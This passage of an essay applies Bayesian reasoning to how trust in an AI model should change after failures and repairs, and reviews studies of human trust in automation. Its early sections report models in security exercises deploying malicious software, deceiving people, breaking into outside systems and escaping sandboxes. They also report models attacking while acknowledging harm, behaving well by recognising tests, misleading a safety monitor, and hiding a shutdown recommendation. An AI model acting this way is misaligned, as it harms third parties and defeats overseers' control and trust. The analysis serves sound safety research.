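| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note to the model prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a great deal of difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. A single sentence in the original prompt saying that the model lacked permission might have prevented this incident. That supports Anthropic's July diagnosis, but it also shows a lasting tendency to assume permission unless something in the context denies it.

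Mythos 5 responded less well. When it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued in about 45% of reruns either way. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it searched for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

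Reminders of the task's limits worked only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so an instruction given once at the start might have had little effect by the end.

The research model's case shows the risk of reading too much into one good outcome. In July Anthropic noted that its most recent model stopped by itself when it realised that the company was real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It might have stopped later if each further action brought another chance of stopping, but the original result was at least partly luck. The same model behaved much better when it was allowed to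 end a broken task without penalty, giving up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

### Changing the model

Anthropic also gave newer models the same transcripts up to the point of decision and recorded how often they declined to continue on the next turn.

| Model making the decision | Mythos 5's transcript | Research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
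| The model from the original incident | 23% | near 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | about 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 85% | about 75% | about 82% |

Mythos 5.1 declined far more often than any of the original models in the same position, so the incidents depended on the models' own tendencies and not on the configuration alone. Opus 5 always declined to continue from Mythos 5's transcript but almost never declined to continue from the research model's, so its safe behaviour in one situation was a poor guide to its behaviour in another. The replays are also limited as evidence, because each newer model had to continue from actions that a different model had chosen, and Anthropic watched it for only one turn.

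Full simulations avoid that problem. Anthropic built exercises on a simulated internet, each solvable only by going outside the permitted limits. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outside party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 4.7, an older model that took part in one of the real incidents, did so in 22%. On this test, the two newer models were therefore clearly better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.7.

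Anthropic advises caution with these percentages. Another AI system ran the simulations and tried to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rates. The models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning correctly identified at least part of the scenario as fake. Nobody knows how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions occur together in ordinary work. The comparison between models is more reliable than any single figure, although Anthropic also has reservations about the precise ranking.

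### Rare overall, frequent under its own conditions

As with Roseville's licence-plate alerts, the rate of these failures depends on the denominator.

| Runs considered | Runs with a serious failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wide scan | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Transcripts in that scan with possible signs of internet access | 7 of 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
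| Security tests in Anthropic's first search | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's challenge | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated exercises | – | 82% |

The gap between the rows is mainly due to the lower rows having far more of the conditions that bring out the behaviour: a long task without supervision, instructions to attack something, no safeguards and, in the simulations, no permitted way to succeed. The rows also differ in what they measure. Some cover several models and others cover one, and the simulations count some actions that might not have qualified as incidents in the scan. No plausible correction for these differences would close a gap this large.

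If the conditions hardly ever occur and the model behaves well without them, then

overall failure rate = share of uses with the conditions × failure rate under them.

Suppose the conditions arise in one use in a million, and the model fails in 80% of those uses. Its overall failure rate is then 0.8 in a million, so someone who uses it to translate letters should apply almost no discount. A security company that plans to run it overnight on exercises of this sort should expect it to fail most of the time. An average of the two discounts would be wrong for both users.

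A long clean record therefore counts for little if it comes from conditions unlike those of the failure. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested with a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. A few runs of such an exercise would almost certainly have revealed the problem, and even a million successful translations could not have made up for their absence.

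### Evidence from many models

Case studies begin with a failure somebody noticed, so they cannot show how strongly conditions affect models in general. To study this question, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at AISI built 11 simulated workplaces for *Propensity Inference*, in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down. They varied 12 features of each situation independently and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models.

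Six of the features were *strategic*, meaning that they affected what a goal-directed system would gain by misbehaving. Examples are a threat to replace the model, or a conflict between its goals and those of the humans. The other six included the wording of instructions, the amount of irrelevant material and the date. The researchers fitted an equation in which

odds of misbehaviour = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂).

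Here b sets the starting level for a particular model in a particular workplace, and each c is the effect of one feature. Adding to the exponent multiplies the odds, as when the instructions multiplied them by 12. Rises from 1% to 2% and from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds.

The largest effects on the model's behaviour came from giving it a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and the humans', telling it to avoid actions people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone. Where goals and goal conflicts had a large effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Whether misbehaving would achieve anything had only a small effect, which is some evidence that the models were not carefully calculating consequences. Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. So a model's conduct under one set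 of instructions can be a poor guide to its conduct under another, even without retraining.

Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no misbehaviour in their first versions of the workplaces, and had to adjust them until some appeared. They tested these adjustments on random combinations of features and models to avoid favouring any one explanation. The results are therefore better evidence of what raises or lowers the rate of misbehaviour than of how often it occurs in real offices. Some models also wrote that they were probably being tested.

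*EigenBench* (2025) compares the two influences more directly. It has language models judge one another's answers against a written statement of values. When the researchers gave models different personas to adopt, the persona prompt accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. These shares depend on the personas and models chosen, and milder personas would have left more of the variation to the models. The scores also measure the values expressed in answers, not errors or break-ins. Still, an alarming screenshot that omits the system prompt may leave out most of the explanation.

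### What a repair does to the discount

Suppose that the assistant in the running example has failed once, so that the probability of its being flawed is 84%. The developer then announces a repair. Suppose also that a successful repair turns a flawed model into a sound one, and that the repair does nothing to a model that was already sound. If the repair has a 70% chance of having worked, then

probability of a flaw after the repair = 0.84 × (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.25.

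The chance that the next answer is wrong is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.001, or about 2.6%. Expected reliability therefore rises from 91.6% to 97.4%, so the discount from the original 99.4% is two percentage points.

| Chance that the repair worked | Probability of a flaw | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 91.6% |
| 50% | 42% | 95.7% |
| 70% | 25% | 97.4% |
| 90% | 8% | 99.1% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 99.8% |

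If a repair has a 94% chance of having worked, the user's trust returns to its original level. If the chance is higher, the user should trust the assistant more than before the failure, because the repair also addresses the 5% suspicion that existed at the start. Similarly, a car with a repaired brake can be safer than one whose brakes nobody has examined. But a repair may leave other faults or create new ones, so full recovery usually needs more than the table suggests.

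A repair also lets trust recover sooner. If there is a 70% chance that the repair worked, recovery takes 18 correct answers in a row instead of 45.

### What counts as evidence of a repair

A developer's announcement of a repair should raise our estimate that it worked, but how far depends on whether the developer has identified the cause. The best evidence is that engineers can switch the fault on and off. xAI could do this by adding and removing lines of instructions, and a company with a routing bug can send the same request to the right server and the wrong one and compare the answers. A repair supported by this kind of test might deserve a probability of success well above 90%.

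Causes in training are harder to isolate. Anthropic could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it found that leaving out some early training exercises contributed. These exercises rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible instead of getting round the obstacle. Anthropic had trained one version with them and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it much more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

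To test the effect, Anthropic took a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more bias, the partly trained copy averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the version given the extra exercises 2.8. They seem to reduce the bias but do not remove it. The scores are also an imperfect guide to the incidents, since several older models scored worse than Mythos 5 but did far less harm in the simulated security exercises. A better score should therefore raise confidence in a repair only moderately.

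A stronger test recreates the conditions of the original failure. If an unrepaired Mythos 5 does severe harm in 82% of simulated runs, it has an 18% chance of avoiding severe harm in one run and about a 0.6% chance of avoiding it in three independent runs. Three runs without severe harm would then be stronger evidence of a repair than thousands of ordinary conversations.

This reasoning fails if the repaired model behaves well because it recognises the test. Such a model would pass whether or not the underlying tendency had gone, so its clean runs would be no evidence of a repair. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's incident with simulated tools and found that Opus 5.5, a later Claude model, never continued the attack. After reading its reasoning, they thought the improvement might partly reflect greater awareness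 of being evaluated.

Better answers to questions about an attack are not good evidence of a repair either, because training a model to give them may not change its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes indicating that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more, the model more often answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was outside the task, but it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often continued in circumstances where they said, when questioned, that continuing would hurt real people.

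*Conditional misalignment* describes a related problem with remedies for emergent misalignment. Treated models seemed well behaved on standard questions, but they misbehaved again when the context resembled the material they had learned the misbehaviour from. Such a model fails in fewer contexts after the remedy, but it still has the disposition. The user should reduce the discount for ordinary questions and keep most of it for contexts close to the original one.

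Developers can also repair the configuration without changing the disposition. Anthropic now blocks attempts to leave a test environment, asks outside testers to state explicitly what is out of bounds, and tells them to confirm that a challenge has a solution. These measures can greatly reduce harm, and someone who always uses the model with them in place can lower the discount accordingly, but they don't help a tester who switches them off.

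A safeguard can also share the weakness it is meant to cover. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the monitor's average miss rate would have badly underestimated the risk, since the monitor was most likely to miss a failure when the model's own reasoning had led to it.

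### Whether a new version inherits the discount

A new version is like a repair that covers many things at once. It may lose the old fault, keep it or acquire another. In the running example, suppose that a new version has a 30% chance of being the same type as the old one, and otherwise has the usual 5% chance of being flawed. The probability that it is flawed is

0.3 × 0.84 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 0.29,

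which gives an expected reliability of 97.1%. That is slightly lower than after the 70% repair, because new training brings a fresh chance of a fault.

The 30% is a guess, and how far to adjust it should depend on the cause of the failure. If the cause was a system prompt or a server, the adjustment should depend on whether the new version uses the same one. If the cause was a training method, much of the discount probably still applies to the new version until the developer changes that method or tests show that the fault is gone. A new version number is very weak evidence by itself. The GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour without changing its name, and the developer fixed the problem by returning to an older version.

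There is enough evidence about Mythos 5.1 to set its discount without guessing. It did severe harm in 33% of Anthropic's simulated security exercises, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. In a set of ordinary programming tasks, it never tried to leave its restricted environment, while Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs. Very little of the discount should therefore carry over to similar programming tasks, but a large part should remain for long, unsupervised security work in which the task may be impossible.

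## How people revise their trust after an AI errs

Since the early 1990s, psychologists and engineers have tested how people's trust changes after a machine makes a mistake. A large fall in trust may be justified, because the right discount depends on how much evidence a person already had. Judging whether people get the discount right requires comparing each result with what the participants had reason to believe.

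Recent experiments suggest that people revise their trust too little within a task, carry those revisions over too readily to other tasks and systems, and hardly revise their trust at all when nobody tells them the right answers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these findings than for others.

### Trust in automation

In an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days and rated their trust in it after every trial (recounted in Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*). Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply each time one failed. A decade later, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that trust falls sharply after errors because people expect automated aids to be almost perfect, which makes errors stand out more than successes.

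Yang and colleagues compared how people's trust in an automated aid changed after right and wrong recommendations. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then, in 40 trials, asked them which of two pictures they had seen. After a first choice, participants received a recommendation from the aid, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They then made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by about four points on average, and a right one raised it by about one and a half.

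Under the beta-binomial model, a failure should also move the estimate further than a success: 2.3 times as far for an aid that is right 70% of the time, 4 times at 80% and 9 times at 90%. The participants' stronger reaction to failures therefore need not reflect a prejudice against machines. Compared with their rises in trust, their falls were about right for the 70% aid but too small for the 90% aid, because the size of their adjustments did not depend significantly on the aid's reliability. The comparison is rough, since a trust rating is not a probability.

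### Algorithm aversion

The best-known result in this field comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Across five studies, about 2,400 participants could bet on either a person's forecasts or a statistical model's.

In the first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They predicted how real past students had ranked among their classmates, using details such as test scores and work experience. First, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. Another group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third saw both their own results and the model's, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

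The model did better than the participants in every study. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the business school task, and 90–97% more in a task about airline passengers. Even so, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of those who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and even they were generally less likely to bet on it. Seeing the human's errors did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human.

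The participants' loss of confidence in the model was probably reasonable. In the first study, the model came within five percentiles on fewer than two forecasts in ten, so anyone who had expected it to be nearly perfect had good reason to think less of it. But people who saw both sets of forecasts were wrong to rate their confidence in the model (2.63 out of 5) about the same as their confidence in themselves (2.66), because the model's average error was smaller. If a model outperforms people by less than they expected, they should lower their confidence in it but still choose its forecasts over their own.

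The model's low hit rate also limits what the study shows about public failures, because watching a forecaster get most of its predictions wrong is very different from learning of one failure by an assistant that is right 99% of the time.

### Insulin doses and blatant mistakes

Lin, in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, tested the idea on 221,000 insulin-dosing decisions and found the opposite pattern. Patients increased their use of a dosing algorithm after their own mistakes by more than they reduced it after the algorithm's mistakes. Lin then ran a laboratory experiment to explain the difference. Feedback shifted people towards humans when they made a single decision, as Dietvorst and colleagues had found, but towards algorithms when they made repeated decisions.

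People have good reasons to be more forgiving when a decision repeats. Someone who will choose again tomorrow can try the algorithm again, lose little and learn from the result, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to commit in advance. A patient who has used an algorithm for hundreds of doses also has a long record to judge it by, so one mistake should count for little. Lin's field data show that people can see an algorithm err without abandoning it, though they do not establish that the patients reacted by the right amount.

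How people respond to a mistake also depends on how obvious it is. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman ran four experiments on errors that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. Such errors put participants off a predictive model in an estimation task, and a language model in a reasoning task, more than equally large errors that were harder to spot. In both tasks, participants also avoided another person who had made the same blatant mistake. Blatant mistakes also seemed to contribute to the aversion to algorithms in a direct replication of an influential earlier study. Much of what looks like a special intolerance of algorithms may therefore be an intolerance of obvious errors by anyone.

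Intolerance of mistakes can be rational, since a mistake that good advisers almost never make is strong evidence that an adviser is bad. This reasoning works less well for AI models, because a task that people find easy may be hard for a model.

### Errors on easy tasks

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for people's mistaken assumption that whatever makes a task hard for a person also makes it hard for an AI. In their laboratory experiments, participants predicted how ChatGPT would do on mathematics problems. Its success had no correlation with how difficult humans found the problems, but participants still relied heavily on human difficulty, even after observing its performance many times. Raux said in an interview with Zaino (*new research highlights the psychology and policy of ai and algorithms*) that people overreact both to successes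 on hard tasks and to mistakes on easy ones.

On those mathematics problems, people clearly depart from the rational standard. They lose too much trust in ChatGPT when it gets an easy problem wrong and gain too much when it solves a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux also tested a parenting-advice chatbot outside the laboratory, and again found that potential users responded to how human-like its errors were.

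A later experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), did not find the expected penalty for mistakes on easy tasks. Its 577 participants saw an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

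The bidding rules gave people a reason to bid what they thought a try was worth. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought a try at that price, not at their bid. People who bid too high could therefore overpay, while those who bid too low could miss a good price. The table compares the average bids with what a try would be worth if the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had just seen.

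| Errors in ten attempts | Value of a try at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Between one error and five, the value of a try falls by 20 cents, but bids fell by only six. The smaller drop could mean that people underreacted, but participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool and could lose money, so they had reason to bid less than its record alone would justify. If these worries cut every bid by 40%, the bids imply expected success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, exactly what a beta prior with a mean of 90% and a weight of 10 would give. The experiment therefore confirms that people rely less on a tool after more errors, but it can't establish that they reacted too little.

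Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The hard diagrams had only a few more boxes than the easy ones, so the contrast may have been too mild to trigger the reaction that Dreyfuss and Raux describe. Participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be fell slightly more after easy errors. Perhaps people think less of a tool that fails at something simple, but not enough to change what they will pay for it.

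### How fast estimates move

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compares people's belief updating with Bayes' rule more directly. The 240 participants used a simulated assistant whose accuracy was fixed at 30% for spotting grammatical errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants either answered the question themselves or let the assistant answer it, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

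Biswas and colleagues needed the weight of each person's prior to calculate how far each estimate should move. Before each task, they asked participants what their estimate would be if the assistant's next answer were correct, and what it would be if the answer were wrong. For example, someone who starts at 80%, and would rise to 82% after a correct answer or fall to 72% after an error, has a beta prior with a weight of 9.

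Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as their own predictions implied. After one error, the estimate of the person in the example would typically have fallen to about 76% instead of 72%. This result is the best evidence that people revise their trust too little within a task, and it conflicts with the popular idea that a few visible errors destroy trust in an AI.

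The true shortfall may be smaller than half, because people may be poor at predicting their own reactions, and random errors in those predictions would make the measured response look weaker than it was. The main analysis also used fewer than half of the 7,200 trials because of strict checks on the predictions, although looser checks gave similar results.

People can revise their trust slowly without taking longer to regain it after an error. If they react half as strongly as a perfect Bayesian to both errors and successes, they lose less trust than they should after an error and then need about as many correct answers as the Bayesian to regain it. Participants also let the assistant answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in their own ability.

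### Learning without the right answers

Biswas and colleagues showed participants the correct answer every time, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what people learn without that feedback. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each.

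The researchers told the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, the wrong answer every time or, in some experiments, each half the time. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the adviser persuaded students on the fifth question.

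| Fifth question | Students learned the answers? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure of | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers came to distrust a consistently wrong adviser. Students who did not learn the answers followed that adviser about as often as a consistently right one (the gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant).

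Most of this is due to a lack of evidence rather than bad reasoning. Each student had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly. The good adviser and the bad one each agreed with two of the student's answers and disagreed with the other two. Students who never learned the correct answers therefore saw the same pattern from both advisers, so under Bayes' rule they had no reason to revise their beliefs.

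The students had one clue, the quality of the adviser's arguments. In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, students who disagreed with it came to agree 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. In a later survey, students without feedback also rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one. They still followed both equally on the fifth question, so they could have made more use of this clue.

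Even students who learned the answers followed the bad adviser 61% of the time when they were unsure. This can be reasonable. A user who starts out expecting 90% accuracy, with a prior weight of 10, should still expect 9/14, or 64%, after four errors in a row, and such an adviser may still be worth following on a question the user can barely answer alone. But an adviser that gets four two-choice questions wrong might be misleading people on purpose, in which case it is best to do the opposite of what it recommends. The students rated accidental error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely, although the researchers had told the adviser to mislead them.

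Trust in the AI adviser started high and fell as people saw evidence of errors. In another of the experiments, AI advisers persuaded people more often than human advisers (83% against 65%), the opposite of algorithm aversion. For people who seldom learn whether an assistant's answers were right, news of a public failure may be the first thing that lowers their initial trust.

### Spillover to other tasks and systems

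Biswas and colleagues also found that beliefs carried over from one task to the next. When participants ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher, they began the next one about 3 points higher, or about 4 points higher in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start each task afresh, so they count any carry-over as a mistake.

This standard is too strict because the participants did not know that the researchers had set each task's accuracy separately, and a model that is good at one task is often good at others. The carry-over corresponds to a link of 0.3 or 0.4 between tasks. That seems high for tasks as different as grammar and travel planning, but it isn't clearly unreasonable for someone who knows nothing else about the assistant. Some people may also give high ratings to everything, which would make beliefs about different tasks look more connected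 than they are.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) provides stronger evidence of a mistake. In its experiment, people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. This assumption may be sensible at first, but people should hold it less strongly when the results contradict it.

People also spread their distrust to other systems. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) had participants use several algorithms for different tasks to test whether one algorithm's poor performance would affect their attitude to unrelated ones. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, the poor performance made participants less willing to use the other algorithms. If the algorithms had nothing in common, one's failure was almost no reason to discount the others, so these participants overreacted.

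In Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), *The AI Double Standard*, the failure was misconduct. Participants read about either an AI or a human assistant. In some versions, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software at work so that it could blame the damage for its own missed deadlines. In others, it installed ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally. The first study had 720 participants. The second had 684, named the assistant Ezal and asked about much broader groups.

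| Group that participants rated | After ordinary conduct | After misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first study) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second study) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In Manoli and colleagues' first study, misconduct by one assistant damaged the reputation of the whole group, with no significant difference between chatbots and humans. In their second, one AI's misconduct made people think worse of all AIs, while one human's hardly changed their opinion of humanity. The researchers call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as much more alike than they see humans.

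Another possible explanation is that the participants had stronger priors about humans than about AIs. They had known people all their lives, so one more dishonest person taught them almost nothing about humans in general. They knew much less about AIs, so it was not irrational in itself for a single case to change their view more.

The size of the effect is harder to defend. In the second study, the misconduct raised the rating of the AI responsible by 2.8 points and the rating of AIs in general by 1.1, about 40% as much. Different developers' models may share some data and methods, but surely not enough to justify so large a shift for all AIs. These ratings measure moral character, though, and someone who thinks worse of AIs morally might still trust them to do arithmetic.

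Other experiments have found similar spillover from ordinary errors. According to Manoli and colleagues, Longoni and colleagues ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants on mistakes in government welfare programmes. An AI's failure lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's failure lowered their opinion of other humans. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports the same pattern in four further experiments and attributes it to people's belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors.

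That belief is partly correct, since an embarrassed employee may take more care the next day and a faulty model will not. But this justifies a lasting discount only for the version that failed. Of the three claims in the summary, the one with the most consistent support across studies is that people spread their distrust too widely, but few of these studies measured how similar the systems were.

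### When an error has consequences

People also lose more trust when an error leads to a bad result. In Yang and colleagues' picture test, some participants first chose the right picture and then received a wrong recommendation. Their trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points if they followed the recommendation and ended up wrong, and by 3.7 points if they kept their original answer. Judging the quality of advice by its result is known as *outcome bias*.

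The aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases, so the discount should be the same under the rational standard. The evidence is imperfect because participants chose which recommendations to follow, and they may have followed the more plausible ones. But a plausible mistake should usually reduce trust in an adviser less than a blatant one, so this selection would make their reaction harder to justify.

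Outcome bias probably matters more for public failures than for a picture test, because failures that do serious harm are more likely to make the news. Suppose a medical chatbot tells two users to take the same wrong dose, and one checks it while the other takes it and falls ill. Only the second case is likely to make the news, although both are equally good evidence about the chatbot's next answer.

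Yang and colleagues found a related effect for correct recommendations. Trust rose by 1.9 points when the aid corrected a participant's mistake, but by only 1.2 when it confirmed a correct choice. They class this as a bias too, but it may be partly sensible. Getting a difficult picture right is stronger evidence of an aid's ability than getting an easy one right, as long as the pictures that are difficult for people are also difficult for the aid.

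### Apology and self-correction

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot corrects its own error. Their 120 participants chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came later from Drew, from a web page or from a second chatbot that the researchers presented as an expert.

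All three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's minds about the false claim, but they affected Drew's reputation differently. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it had corrected itself, 4.79 when the expert chatbot had corrected it and 4.76 when the web page had. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility. However, the experiment had no comparison group in which Drew made no error, so it shows only that participants trusted Drew more when it corrected itself than when another source did.

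Rating a model higher for correcting itself can be rational. If a model finds and reports half of its errors before anyone acts on them, the answers it leaves uncorrected are more reliable than its raw error rate suggests. But one correction is weak evidence that a model does this reliably. In this experiment, the researchers planned both the false claim and the correction, so Drew's apparent honesty did not show whether it would catch its next mistake.

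Words alone seem to restore trust only partly. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after repeated failures. Demonstrating that a system had improved worked better, and in one case raised trust above its original level. People who respond this way are close to the rational standard, because a demonstrated improvement is evidence of a repair, while a developer can apologise whether or not it has fixed the fault.

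### Failures people only hear about

Most of these participants saw the errors themselves, and they usually saw the successes too, so they knew how many attempts the errors came from. People who read about an error in the news rarely know that, so it is risky to apply the laboratory results to public failures.

In the experiments by Manoli and colleagues and by Longoni and colleagues, participants read about a failure instead of experiencing it, which is closer to how people learn about failures from the news. The experiments found wide spillover, but they used invented cases and did not test how reactions depended on how often the system had worked.

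Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements by language models. Of those who used such models, 49% said that these errors had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight fall and 31% a significant one. Some in the last group had not known that models made such errors, and seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw a real example. One of them wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT.

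A large fall in trust may have been right for people who learned from the failure that a whole category of error existed. People who already knew about that category had little reason to change their trust after one more example. The 49% whose trust stayed the same may therefore have been reasoning well, or may not have been paying attention, and this kind of survey cannot distinguish the two.

People who underreact to evidence in the laboratory could easily overreact to news of an AI's failure. Suppose a reader gives a popular model a 5% probability of being the bad model from the earlier publicity example, which fails once in 10,000 uses rather than once in a million. Learning that the model has had at least one public failure in a billion uses should raise that probability to only about 8%. A reader who mistakes the headline for the result of a random check would calculate 84%. Even if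 the reader moved only half as far as that calculation implied, as Biswas's participants did, they would end up at about 44%, more than five times the correct probability. Researchers could test for this mistake by showing two groups the same failure and telling one that it came from a thousand uses and the other that it came from a billion.

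## What checking an output does to the discount

Someone who hears that a model has failed may be able to check its next output rather than rely only on its record. A conclusive check removes the discount, and an imperfect one shrinks it.

### Screening off

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines two people who make equally surprising claims about rocks. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. If they only assert their claims, a listener should believe Barry much more readily. But if both give full technical arguments that are equally good, and the references check out, a listener who can follow the arguments has very little reason to prefer Barry's claim.

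Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the probability of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that figure, because night matters only through its effect on the sprinkler. Probability theorists say that knowing whether the sprinkler is on *screens off* the night.

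Expert opinion works in a similar way. True claims tend to have good evidence behind them, and experts tend to notice it, so an expert's belief is a sign that good evidence exists. Someone who has examined the evidence no longer needs the sign:

P(claim is true | argument and expert's opinion) = P(claim is true | argument).

A model's past failures help predict how good its next argument will be. But a mathematician who has followed every step of a proof already knows how good that proof is, so they can ignore both the model's past failures and its past successes.

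The equation holds exactly only if the examination is complete, and Yudkowsky accepts that it never quite is. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a single step may take intuitions built over thirty years. In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that people give full technical arguments in only a few fields, and often present only a small part of what convinced them. Another commenter warned that popular cranks benefit from listeners who overestimate how much they understand, since one unnoticed flaw can ruin an argument. If a user skims a chatbot's long legal analysis and finds it convincing, the chatbot's track record therefore still matters almost as much as it did before.

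### An imperfect check

Suppose that a check passes 99% of correct outputs and 2% of wrong ones. In the running example, one failure lowers the probability that the next answer is correct from 99.4% to 91.6%. If that answer then passes the check,

probability that it is correct = (0.916 × 0.99) ÷ (0.916 × 0.99 + 0.084 × 0.02) ≈ 99.8%.

The same calculation starting from 99.4% gives 99.99%. The check has cut a gap of nearly eight percentage points to about 0.2. How much of the discount remains depends mainly on how many wrong outputs get through:

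| Wrong outputs that pass | Reliability without the earlier failure | Reliability after it | Remaining discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 99.4% | 91.6% | 7.8 points |
| 50% | 99.7% | 95.6% | 4.1 points |
| 20% | 99.9% | 98.2% | 1.7 points |
| 2% | 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.2 points |
| 0.1% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 0.01 points |
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Yudkowsky's equation describes the bottom row.

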